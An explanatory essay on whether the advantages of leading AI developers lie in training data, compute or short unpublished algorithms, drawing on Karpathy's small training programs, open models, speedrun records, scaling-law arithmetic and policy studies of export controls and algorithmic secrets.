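# Whether the secrets of language model training lie in data and compute rather than in the algorithm

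## Data, algorithm and compute in the training of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which companies train by running a learning procedure over a very large body of text, on thousands of specialized chips, often for months. These companies have become less open about training. OpenAI published much more about GPT-2 in 2019 than about GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone who wants to write disclosure rules for AI developers, or to keep the technology from a rival country, therefore has to judge what the unpublished part is, which could be the text, the chips, the procedure or the skill of the staff.

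### The AI triad

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Buchanan summarized the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power (or "compute") the AI triad. Developers who use machine learning specify only how the system should learn, and supply examples. Older AI programs worked differently. The makers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, programmed in advice from grandmasters.

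Buchanan's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator. The engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and ran their algorithm on high-performance computers for days. Buchanan described GPT-3 as an algorithm "with around 175 billion learned parameters". This description conflates the algorithm, which people write, with the parameters, which are numbers produced by training.

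### A training run in order

The steps are easy to follow in a very small model. Andrej Karpathy's 2026 essay *microgpt* presents a 200-line program that trains one on about 32,000 first names so that it can produce similar new names.

Training a commercial model starts with trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, which engineers strip of duplicates, filter for quality and mix in chosen proportions. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each with its own number. Karpathy's program uses 27 tokens, one for each letter and one to separate the names. Commercial tokenizers use whole words and fragments of words, with a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

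The model is a long formula that takes the tokens so far and gives a probability for each token that could come next. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Karpathy's model has 4,192 parameters, GPT-2 had 1.6 billion, and he puts models of GPT-4's class in the hundreds of billions. The formula's structure is called the architecture. Nearly all large language models use some version of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It alternates between attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a stage that processes each position separately.

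Training then repeats a short loop. Suppose the program has drawn the name "emma". It feeds the model the opening marker and the "e", then reads off the probability that the model gives to "m", the letter that follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model gave "m" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that gives each of 27 tokens an equal probability has a loss of −ln(1/27), or about 3.3. The program calculates the loss at every position in the name and takes the average.

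Next it computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. Karpathy gives a toy example, L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, so the gradient with respect to a is 4. A language model's loss is the same kind of expression with far more terms. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss to compute all the gradients in one pass.

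In the last step of the loop, the optimizer changes the parameters. The simplest optimizer subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. Karpathy uses Adam, a common choice, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for recent gradients and v for their squares. Apart from some small corrections, Adam subtracts the learning rate times m/√v, which adapts the step size for each parameter to its past gradients. Then the loop starts again with another name. Over 1,000 rounds, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss of Karpathy's model falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. This is roughly equivalent to going from a blind guess among 27 characters to one among 11.

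All of this is pretraining, and it produces a model that completes documents. Post-training turns that model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers replace the documents with curated conversations and keep the same training loop; as Karpathy remarks, nothing changes algorithmically. In reinforcement learning, the model trains partly on its own text. It generates answers, which a person, another model or an automatic checker scores, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

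The algorithm, in the narrow sense, is the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the update rule, which stay fixed when the text or the chips change. A recipe is the full set of choices for one run, which also includes the data mixture, the order and pace of training, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

### Counting compute

Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the training compute. The standard approximation is

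C = 6ND.

The factor of 6 covers one forward and one backward pass, as Pearce and Song explain in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 operations. The backward pass adds about 4 more because the program needs gradients for the intermediate results as well as for the parameters.

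Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes C = 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need nearly five years for this, and a thousand such chips would need less than two days if they lost no time exchanging results. Karpathy's run, at about seven predictions per name, takes something like 2 × 10⁸ FLOP. The larger run uses around 300 trillion times as much compute and goes through essentially the same loop.

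The formula doesn't determine how to divide compute between parameters and text, since the same C can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) fitted curves to many small training runs and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into more parameters. Two years later, DeepMind's study of its Chinchilla model found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier result was wrong partly because the models were small and partly because the count of N left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers.

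Researchers like to express improvements in units of compute because a small drop in loss can match the effect of a large increase in compute. The same 2020 paper reports that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.057, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 12 percent. A better algorithm that lowers the loss by 4 percent therefore has roughly the same effect as doubling the compute.

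The unit is the compute-efficiency gain: the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. For example:

- The old algorithm needs 6 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss.
- The new algorithm needs 2 × 10²² FLOP to reach the same loss, so its compute-efficiency gain is 3.

A developer with a more efficient algorithm can train an equally good model with less compute, or use the same compute to train a better one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the common term "effective compute" for the amount of compute actually used multiplied by the efficiency gain from the algorithm.

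A single factor is often too simple a measure of an algorithm's gain, because the gain can depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) compute matches training with the old one on C. If f is 2 in a small run and 20 in a large one, the improvement is a scale-dependent innovation. A thief would get little out of it without a great many chips.

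Such measurements also differ in what they count as "the algorithm", which causes some of the disagreement about secrets. Gundlach and colleagues include the learning-rate schedule and the split between parameters and data, which belong to the recipe in the narrower vocabulary above. Epoch AI's estimates of "software progress" also include better data, and the essay concedes that the common label "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for that reason. One person may therefore credit algorithms, and another data, for the same improvement.

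### Four meanings of "simple"

People who look at a short training program tend to conclude that the algorithm is simple, and that there is therefore not much in it to hide. The word can carry at least four claims:

- The algorithm is short to write down.
- It was cheap to discover.
- It adds little to performance, compared with whatever a competent team would use without it.
- Everyone already has it.

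Each claim about the algorithm needs different evidence. Counting lines of code settles whether it is short. How hard it was to discover depends on how much research went into finding it, including the failed attempts. Its effect on performance is measured by gains in compute efficiency. Judging whether it is secret requires finding out which developers use which methods.

The whole method of the RSA cipher fits on an index card, yet it lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and publishes n along with an exponent e. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power e and sends the remainder after division by n. In practice, only someone who knows the two primes can work out the exponent that reverses this.

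The formula for RSA encryption, which every web browser came to contain, is short, but it was hard to find, it added a lot, and for several years almost nobody had it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had argued by 1970 that a cipher could work without a secret key shared beforehand, which every cipher then in use required. His colleagues failed to devise one for about three years, until Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, did it in an evening in 1973. GCHQ kept his result classified until 1997, and the method became public only because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently in 1977. The US government tried to restrict access to it in the 1970s and failed, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses to show how hard algorithms are to govern.

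The comparison with RSA is limited, because anyone with a computer can use RSA once they know the formula, whereas a training algorithm produces nothing impressive without a great deal of text and hardware. The Transformer may be the closer case, because every developer has it and it still adds a great deal to performance.

### Text, code and machines as things to hide or control

A year before his triad paper, Buchanan (2019), in *Export Control Reform Implementation*, went through the three inputs for the US Senate's banking committee and asked how each would respond to export controls. Companies already guard their data, he said, and contracts or classification protect it better than export law could. Researchers mostly post their algorithms online, and decades of government attempts to stop the export of computer code had usually been futile. Computers are physical goods, so if controls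 were going to work anywhere he expected it to be on chips and on the equipment for making them, provided that allied countries joined in. In late 2025, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he listed the centrality of computing power among the hypotheses that he could not prove in 2021 and that had since come true. (He was grading his own forecast.)

Sastry and colleagues explain this ranking by what they call the "copy problem" of data and algorithms. Once a file is on the internet, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. A chip has finite capacity, so whatever one user occupies is unavailable to others, and its owner can refuse access. Sastry and colleagues therefore rate compute high, data medium and algorithms low on excludability, which is how easily others can be kept from using something. Large clusters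 of chips are also hard to hide, because they fill buildings and draw megawatts of power. Sastry and colleagues are arguing for the governance of compute, and their ratings are judgments that mostly concern what a government can do about material already in circulation. A company can more easily keep others from using a method it has never published, and they expect leading developers to share less about their algorithms in future.

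Training methods may be hard to keep secret, because they can leak without anyone copying a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines algorithmic insights, which it defines as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Some could be passed on in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The study identifies 44 ways an adversary might obtain them.

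Employees do not fit neatly into a scheme of three inputs. Sastry and colleagues treat talent as a secondary input that the other three all require. They observe that talent is hard to measure and that civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it. A team's know-how, meaning what it can do but has never fully written down, can move when people change jobs, though it is unclear how much of it one person can carry.

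People disagree about what a leading developer has that others could not easily get. One view is that the algorithm is short and public, so the secrets must lie in data and compute. Another is that short algorithmic secrets exist and are very valuable. A third is that few developers know how to train at scale.

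## The view that the algorithm is short and public

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has for years published small programs that train language models. The smallest is the name generator microgpt, from February 2026. Karpathy wrote at the top of the code: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." If he is right, anyone can download the method behind ChatGPT and read it in an afternoon. A company with a better chatbot must then owe its lead to something else, presumably its data and chips.

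Karpathy doesn't take this last step. He calls microgpt an art project and wrote a guide to it for people who want to know how the models work, and he doesn't mention trade secrets or export controls in either place. But the step is a natural one, and it looks safer the larger the models that public code can train.

### microgpt, part by part

microgpt needs nothing beyond Python's standard library. An earlier version had 243 lines, and *The Illustrated MicroGPT* quotes Karpathy's announcement that a simpler way of computing gradients had brought it down to 200.

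Loading the names and setting up the 27 tokens takes about ten lines. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients, takes about 40. The program wraps every number in an object that also stores which numbers it was computed from and how fast it changes with each of them. For a product a × b, these rates are b and a. The model needs only six basic operations, all with simple rates: addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). Backpropagation then multiplies the stored rates along each path back from the loss and adds the products where paths meet. PyTorch, the library most researchers use, does the same with large arrays of numbers.

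The network is a function of about 35 lines. For each token, it looks up 16 numbers for the token and another 16 for its position in the name, and adds the two lists. The attention step then multiplies the result by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 16 numbers long, and splits each of these into four "heads" of four numbers. Each head scores every token so far by multiplying the current token's query by that token's key entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by 2 (the square root of the head's length). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights. After reading "emm", for example, a trained head might put most of its weight on the "e", so its output would indicate that a vowel came up recently.

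A fourth matrix mixes the outputs of the heads, and the function adds the result to the list it had before attention. A second stage expands the 16 numbers to 64, applies ReLU, reduces them to 16 and adds the result to its input. The last matrix turns the 16 numbers into 27 scores, one for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The training loop, including the Adam optimizer, has fewer than 30 lines. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls linearly towards zero over the 1,000 steps.

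To generate a name, the program feeds in the boundary token, draws a letter at random according to the model's probabilities, feeds that letter back in and continues until it draws the boundary token again. Before each draw, it divides the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5, which makes likely letters even likelier. The program would ordinarily pick a letter 2.7 times as often as one whose score is 1 lower, but at this temperature the ratio is 7.4. The results include "kamon", "karai", "vialan" and "anna".

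All 4,192 parameters sit in the matrices that the code defines:

| Part of the model | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | 27 × 16 | 432 |
| Position lookup | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Attention, four matrices | 4 × 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Second stage, two matrices | 2 × 64 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Output scores | 27 × 16 | 432 |

The whole run takes only about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-2 at around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is ten trillion times as much, and xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶. (The companies themselves rarely publish such figures.)

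None of the parts is new. Researchers published backpropagation in its familiar form in 1986, Adam in 2014 and residual connections (which add each stage's output to its input) in 2015, all before the Transformer. Commenters on the code have since posted versions in Rust, Zig, Julia and CUDA. One of them got an AI agent to write its own microgpt from high-level guidance, without editing the code by hand. The method is so public that language models have learned it from what people have written about it.

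### What "just efficiency" covers

Karpathy also lists what companies change to get from microgpt to a product like ChatGPT. He writes that these changes make the core algorithm work at scale without altering it. The list includes two kinds of change, and the difference between them matters for secrecy.

Some of the changes make the code more efficient without changing the mathematics. Production code processes whole arrays of numbers at once, on chips built for the purpose. Another commenter rewrote microgpt with NumPy, a standard array library, and gradients worked out by hand, and measured a speed-up of about 250 times for the same calculation. Such changes are necessary, because GPT-2's training run would take around 20 million years at microgpt's pace on a laptop.

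Other changes on the list alter the formula. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters for the same compute. Newer models also replace ReLU with a more elaborate function and represent the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. If the architecture is part of the algorithm, a model with these changes runs a different but closely related algorithm to microgpt's. The changes are efficiency improvements only in the sense that they let a model reach a given quality with less compute.

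The claim that "everything else is just efficiency" is defensible, but it would still be true if a company had an unpublished change that cut its compute bill by a factor of ten, because that change would also be an efficiency gain.

### Reproducing GPT-2

A program that invents names is weak evidence about chatbots. Karpathy's larger programs are better evidence because we can compare the models they produce with GPT-2, an industry product.

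Karpathy's early programs cover pretraining. Simon Willison (2022), a programmer and blogger, described minGPT as a few hundred lines with extensive comments. Its successor, nanoGPT, has two main files of about 300 lines each, one for the model and one for training. Karpathy used it to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in about four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. In 2024 he wrote llm.c, which implements training without PyTorch, directly in C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. That July he used it to train a model the size of the full GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s, a newer chip, for $672.

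nanochat, from October 2025, goes from raw text to a working chatbot. It has about 8,000 lines, according to Willison (2025), and includes the tokenizer, pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and a web page for chatting. The first version had 561 million parameters and trained mostly on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of filtered web pages. It took about four hours and $100 on eight rented H100s. Its maker's own verdict is modest: the *nanochat* documentation puts the run at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and compares talking to the result with talking to a kindergartener.

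The documentation measures progress by the CORE score, which combines 22 standard tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. The first nanochat, at 0.2219, fell short of it after four hours and needed about twelve to pass it. By the end of January 2026 the time was down to about three hours, and it has kept falling:

| Date | Hours on eight H100s | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | Starting point |
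| 2 February | 2.91 | Larger model, 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | A million tokens per training step |
| 4 March | 2.02 | New dataset, Nvidia's ClimbMix |
| By 11 March | 1.80 | About 20 changes found by AI agents |

The last row comes from The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). This is not a strong source, but the figures agree with the documentation up to that point. *train your own chatgpt*, a blog post by the software vendor Apidog, gives a later record of 1.65 hours.

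Swapping the dataset cut the time by 27 percent. The previous two rounds of changes, to the model's size, the arithmetic and the size of each step, had together saved 9 percent. This is fair evidence for the view, but it comes from only a handful of entries on one leaderboard, and the AI agents then saved another 11 percent by changing the code.

Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 168 hours on Google's chips. The run of 4 March cost about $48, at $24 an hour for the eight H100s, or about 1/900 as much. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, his write-up of the project, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data together, so the fall in price doesn't measure the contribution of any one of them.

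For the question of secrecy, the reproduction itself matters more than its price. Training a model as good as GPT-2 no longer requires anything OpenAI knew but hadn't published in 2019, because the code, the text and the settings are all public. The user of nanochat picks the number of layers, and the program calculates most of the other settings from it, including the width of the network, the learning rates and the length of training.

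### Improving the algorithm in the open

The basic algorithm could be public while companies keep the improvements to themselves. One public contest is informative because its whole history is on record.

The NanoGPT speedrun began with the model that llm.c had reproduced. Contestants must use eight H100s to train a language model as fast as they can to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public set of web text. An early entry in the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository had 446 lines, about half as many as the llm.c training program it started from, although short code was never the aim.

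By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted all the records by where each idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or a software library gave a 6.7-fold speed-up. Existing ideas that they adapted substantially gave a further 3.0-fold speed-up, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold. These factors multiply, so published work accounts for most of the improvement. METR sorted the records with the help of an AI model, and the line between adapting and inventing is a matter of judgment, but the ranking would probably stay the same even if many records were reclassified.

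Many of the improvements are simple enough to explain in a sentence. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes one that arranges the text so that each chip sees the beginnings of at least 16 different documents at every step, which makes the gradients less noisy. (Whether to call that data or algorithm is a fair question.)

The contest's best-known invention is Muon, a short optimization algorithm. Adam treats each parameter separately, whereas Muon works with the whole matrix of a layer's parameters. It takes a running average of the gradients, a matrix M of the same shape. M can be factored as M = USVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and S gives the strength of the gradient in each. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so that weak directions get as large a step as strong ones. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, but a few matrix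 multiplications, known as a Newton–Schulz iteration, approximate UVᵀ well enough. METR notes that the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both far larger models, later used Muon.

Newcomers can still contribute. In May 2026, three classmates on a Yale course lowered the record to 81.2 seconds. They gave individual attention heads an adjustable gate, which let them cut 30 training steps. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), their account of the work, reports that the change saved 0.6 seconds and followed dozens of failed experiments. The next month, software that proposes and tests ideas by itself reached 77.5 seconds, according to *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the company Recursive's account of its own system.

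The contest is limited as evidence because its rules allow at most 124 million active parameters, and a trick that helps a model of that size may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. METR makes this point, as does *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis from the team behind the Gundlach paper on scale-dependent innovations, which also argues that contestants exploit quirks of the benchmark. The reverse problem is more serious for the view that everything is public. An improvement that helps only at very large scale would never show up in a race that lasts a minute and a half, and the companies with enough chips to find it have little reason to publish it.

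### Fully open models

The strongest public evidence comes from models trained at much greater expense, whose makers release the weights, training data, code and recipe. The leading example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 and updated to Olmo 3.1 in December. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens. By C = 6ND, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, some 25,000 times the compute of nanochat's run.

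In the institute's own tests, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size. Qwen's developers published its weights but not its training data, and they trained it on several times as much text. So a team working entirely in the open came close to a good commercial model. Olmo 3 didn't match the best closed models of the time, and the institute didn't claim that it had.

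This leaves considerably less room for secrets, since building a model as capable as Olmo 3 requires none. The evidence doesn't show whether building a better model does, because the leading closed models differ from Olmo 3 in many ways at once. Going by the estimate for Grok 4, a leading developer in 2025 was already using several hundred times as much compute on a model, and it also had data that the Allen Institute didn't. The compute, the data or unpublished algorithms could each explain the difference in quality.

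### The argument in premises

The case for looking to data and compute rests on more than the existence of small programs. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The best models come from a published algorithm, give or take some details.
2. This algorithm produces better models when it gets more data and compute.
3. Many teams are able to implement it.
4. Therefore, a team with the same data and compute could train an equally good model.
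5. Therefore, what a developer can keep secret, or a government can control, is mainly data and compute.

It is clear that many teams can implement the algorithm at the scale of nanochat, and fairly clear that they can at the scale of Olmo 3. At larger scales, it depends on whether training requires skills that only a few teams have. Karpathy himself warns that a wrong setting in a large run can waste millions of dollars of compute.

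The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more data and compute produce better models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes it as the idea that "relatively simple algorithms" keep improving as they get more data and compute. His view is worth taking seriously because his company competes on the quality of its models, which gives him a commercial reason to believe in his researchers' cleverness, yet he gives scale much of the credit. The fitted curves in the 2020 scaling-law paper support this view, at least for pretraining loss.

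But the hypothesis doesn't say that all simple algorithms are equally good, and the argument needs something close to that. Suppose a public algorithm reaches a loss of

L = aC^(−0.057),

where a is a constant and the exponent is the one from the 2020 paper. Now suppose a company has a private version with a compute-efficiency gain of g at every scale. Its loss is

L = a(gC)^(−0.057).

Both algorithms are simple, and both improve with compute exactly as the scaling hypothesis predicts. With g = 3, the company's loss is about 6 percent lower at any given budget, and a competitor with the public version has to spend three times as much to catch up. If the competitor can't buy three times as many chips, it stays behind. So one can fully accept the scaling hypothesis and still think that algorithmic secrets are very valuable. The hypothesis does imply, though, that enough extra compute makes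 up for lacking a secret.

The remaining claim is that the best models come from a published algorithm, "give or take some details", and its truth depends largely on how much those details include. There is decent evidence for the broad outline. People need to know an open-weight model's architecture to run it, so developers have to reveal it, and it is nearly always a Transformer with modifications from the published literature. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to infer the method from the models' resemblance to open ones in behavior, from what former employees say, and from the lack of any sign of something radically different. It would be surprising if the leading companies had stopped using gradient descent on a next-token loss as the basis of pretraining, but much less surprising if each had a dozen unpublished modifications.

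A working small copy settles less than it seems to, but it does prove that the method is known. It also proves that predicting the next token, computing gradients and adjusting the parameters are enough, without any other kind of step, to produce a program that has learned the patterns in its text. People who suspect that chatbots depend on an undisclosed trick of a completely different sort can run microgpt and watch the loss fall.

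A copy cannot prove that the leading companies use the same recipe. It shows one way to reach a certain level of performance, but not whether someone else can reach that level with less compute or go beyond it. For example, nanochat reaches GPT-2's level with roughly a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the original. If someone had compared a faithful copy of GPT-2 with nanochat's code in 2019, both would have looked like short programs for training a Transformer. The large difference in compute would have come from the training text and from details that are easy to overlook.

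A direct test would be to give a capable outside team the data and compute of a leading developer, but only published algorithms, and compare the two models. If the outsiders' model were as good, the view would be right about the algorithm, and if it were worse, the gap would show how much the developer's unpublished details and experience contributed together. No company has an incentive to run this experiment, so the available evidence is less direct, such as measurements of individual algorithmic improvements.

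## The view that short algorithmic secrets are worth a great deal

Amodei credits scale with much of the improvement in models, but he also thinks competitors would gain a lot by stealing his company's methods. In March 2025 he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank. In the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he lists help against industrial espionage third among his proposals to the White House, after controls on chip exports and government testing of models. Among the industry's algorithmic secrets, he said, "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

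He gave no example, the figure is round, and he was asking the government for help. But the idea behind the figure is consistent with his description of the algorithms as "relatively simple" at the start of the same event. A short method is easy to copy even if it was expensive to find and is valuable to use.

### Putting a price on a few lines

Suppose a company is about to spend $1 billion on compute for a training run, and one of its researchers finds a change to the optimizer that produces an equally good model for 10 percent less. The change saves the company $100 million on that run, whether it takes three lines of code or thirty thousand, and it may save money on later runs too.

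The same change would have saved only about $4,300 on the original GPT-2 run. So Amodei's figure is believable mainly because training has become so expensive, and a short secret is worth most to someone about to use a lot of compute.

There are two ways to price a larger improvement. With a budget of B and a compute-efficiency gain of g, the company saves

B(1 − 1/g),

while a competitor without the secret has to spend an extra

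B(g − 1)

to match the company's full-budget model. For the 10 percent saving, g is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the two formulas give similar answers: $100 million and $111 million. For a gain of 3 they give $667 million and $2 billion. The second figure also assumes that the competitor can buy the extra chips.

Most of the cost of finding an improvement is outside the final training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of compute. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, this figure left out earlier research and test runs, and outside analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

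DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish the Chinchilla rule that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Anyone who heard the rule could skip most of those experiments and apply it by changing numbers in the settings, without writing new code.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the algorithmic breakthroughs then under way would, within a few years, matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought these breakthroughs mattered much more than export controls, which he guessed had roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies.

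Part of his reasoning is arithmetic. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A developer whose algorithms are t years ahead then has an advantage equivalent to 10^(t/2) times the compute:

| Lead in algorithms | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
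| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

To get a 10- to 100-fold advantage from steady progress alone, American companies would need to be two to four years ahead. Aschenbrenner expected them to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He argued that outsiders underrated this lead because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years before, so open models were still quite good. He expected the gaps between companies, between countries and between closed and open models to widen a lot now that the leading companies had stopped publishing.

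The rest of his case, which didn't depend on steady progress, was that developers were about to run out of useful text and that more chips wouldn't get them past this "data wall". He thought they would need a new kind of training, based on reinforcement learning or on text that models write themselves, and that a country without it couldn't get past the wall however many chips it had.

He also predicted that the secrets would get out. Thousands of people had access to them, security was no better than at an ordinary startup, and he expected key breakthroughs to reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He thought better security could prevent this, because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. His model was the quantitative trading firm. People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out their firm's edge,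 yet these firms keep their secrets. (Trading firms have an advantage here, since many of them bind departing staff with non-compete agreements, which are void in California.)

More than two years later, the forecast looks right about the kind of breakthrough but wrong about how long it would stay exclusive. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Such models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In March 2025, Amodei told his CFR audience that this approach, which OpenAI had introduced and Anthropic had also adopted, reduced the need for new data.

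But DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, and a description of the method in January 2025, four months after o1. By Aschenbrenner's arithmetic, a four-month lead is worth about 1.5 times the compute. Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American ones, and said this worried him. R1 doesn't confirm the prediction about leaks, because a competitor that works out a method itself ends up with the same knowledge as one that steals it.

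Statistical evidence from the same period also goes against the larger numbers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among training compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 to about 69 percent correct. If a developer's models score that much higher than their compute and release period predict, they count as ten times more compute-efficient.

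Some smaller models are up to 61 times as efficient as others, and which company built a model explains 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance. But the best model at the end of the period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B, while progress shared by all developers was worth only a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that secret methods mainly help companies build small, cheap models.

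This is a fair test of the claim that secrets drive the frontier, but it has three weaknesses. The "secret sauce" in the regression includes datasets and help from larger models as well as algorithms. Compute is estimated with the formula 6ND, which omits the compute of any larger model that wrote the training text, so a small model trained on a strong model's output looks very efficient. And GPT-4.5 isn't a reasoning model, so the comparison at the frontier barely tests the breakthrough that Aschenbrenner expected to matter most.

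Explaining progress over time is also different from explaining which company is ahead. A 5,000-fold increase in compute will be the main factor in any account of how models improved between 2023 and 2025. But two companies competing in the same year may have similar numbers of chips, and then a threefold advantage from algorithms could decide which has the better model. The results are consistent with valuable secrets of that size, but not with a lasting 100-fold advantage at the frontier.

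After allowing for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th percentile. Some of this gap must come from models built for different purposes, but it suggests that a company with good methods doesn't get the same benefit from them every time, which makes it harder to think of the secret sauce as something a company simply has.

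### What RAND counts as an insight

The RAND study of July 2026 is the most detailed treatment of how to protect such secrets. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into those for pretraining, those for post-training, and those for running a finished model. They count methods for cleaning and selecting data as insights, but exclude the raw datasets, the model weights and anything already widely known, such as backpropagation.

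The study's list of examples shows how small an insight can be. One is gradient clipping, a safeguard against a single bad batch of text that would otherwise throw the parameters far off course. If the gradient g is longer than some limit c, the program shortens it to length c:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖).

This is one line of code, and it can prevent the collapse of a long training run.

Another example, low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper by reducing the number of parameters to train. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million parameters. The developer freezes this matrix and trains only two thin ones, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, whose product is added to it. Together the thin matrices have 65,536 parameters, or 1/256 as many. The shortest example on the list needs no code. Researchers found that some models do better on reasoning problems when the user adds "let's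 think step by step" to the question.

These examples are all public, as a published study requires, so they show that short insights can be valuable but not how many valuable ones companies still keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to estimate what stealing any particular insight would be worth. They argue that insights matter strategically, relying partly on an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts compute needs about threefold a year. That rate covers the whole field, including published research, so it is a poor guide to what any one company's secrets are worth.

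A better argument in the study is that a thief can apply a stolen training method to every later model, while stolen weights provide only one model, which will soon be out of date. If an adversary had learned how to train models on human feedback before researchers published the technique, it could have made each of its later models more useful. But the thief also needs chips, data and engineers who can make the method work. Without these, its best option may be to sell the method to someone who has them.

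### Why a short secret is hard to keep

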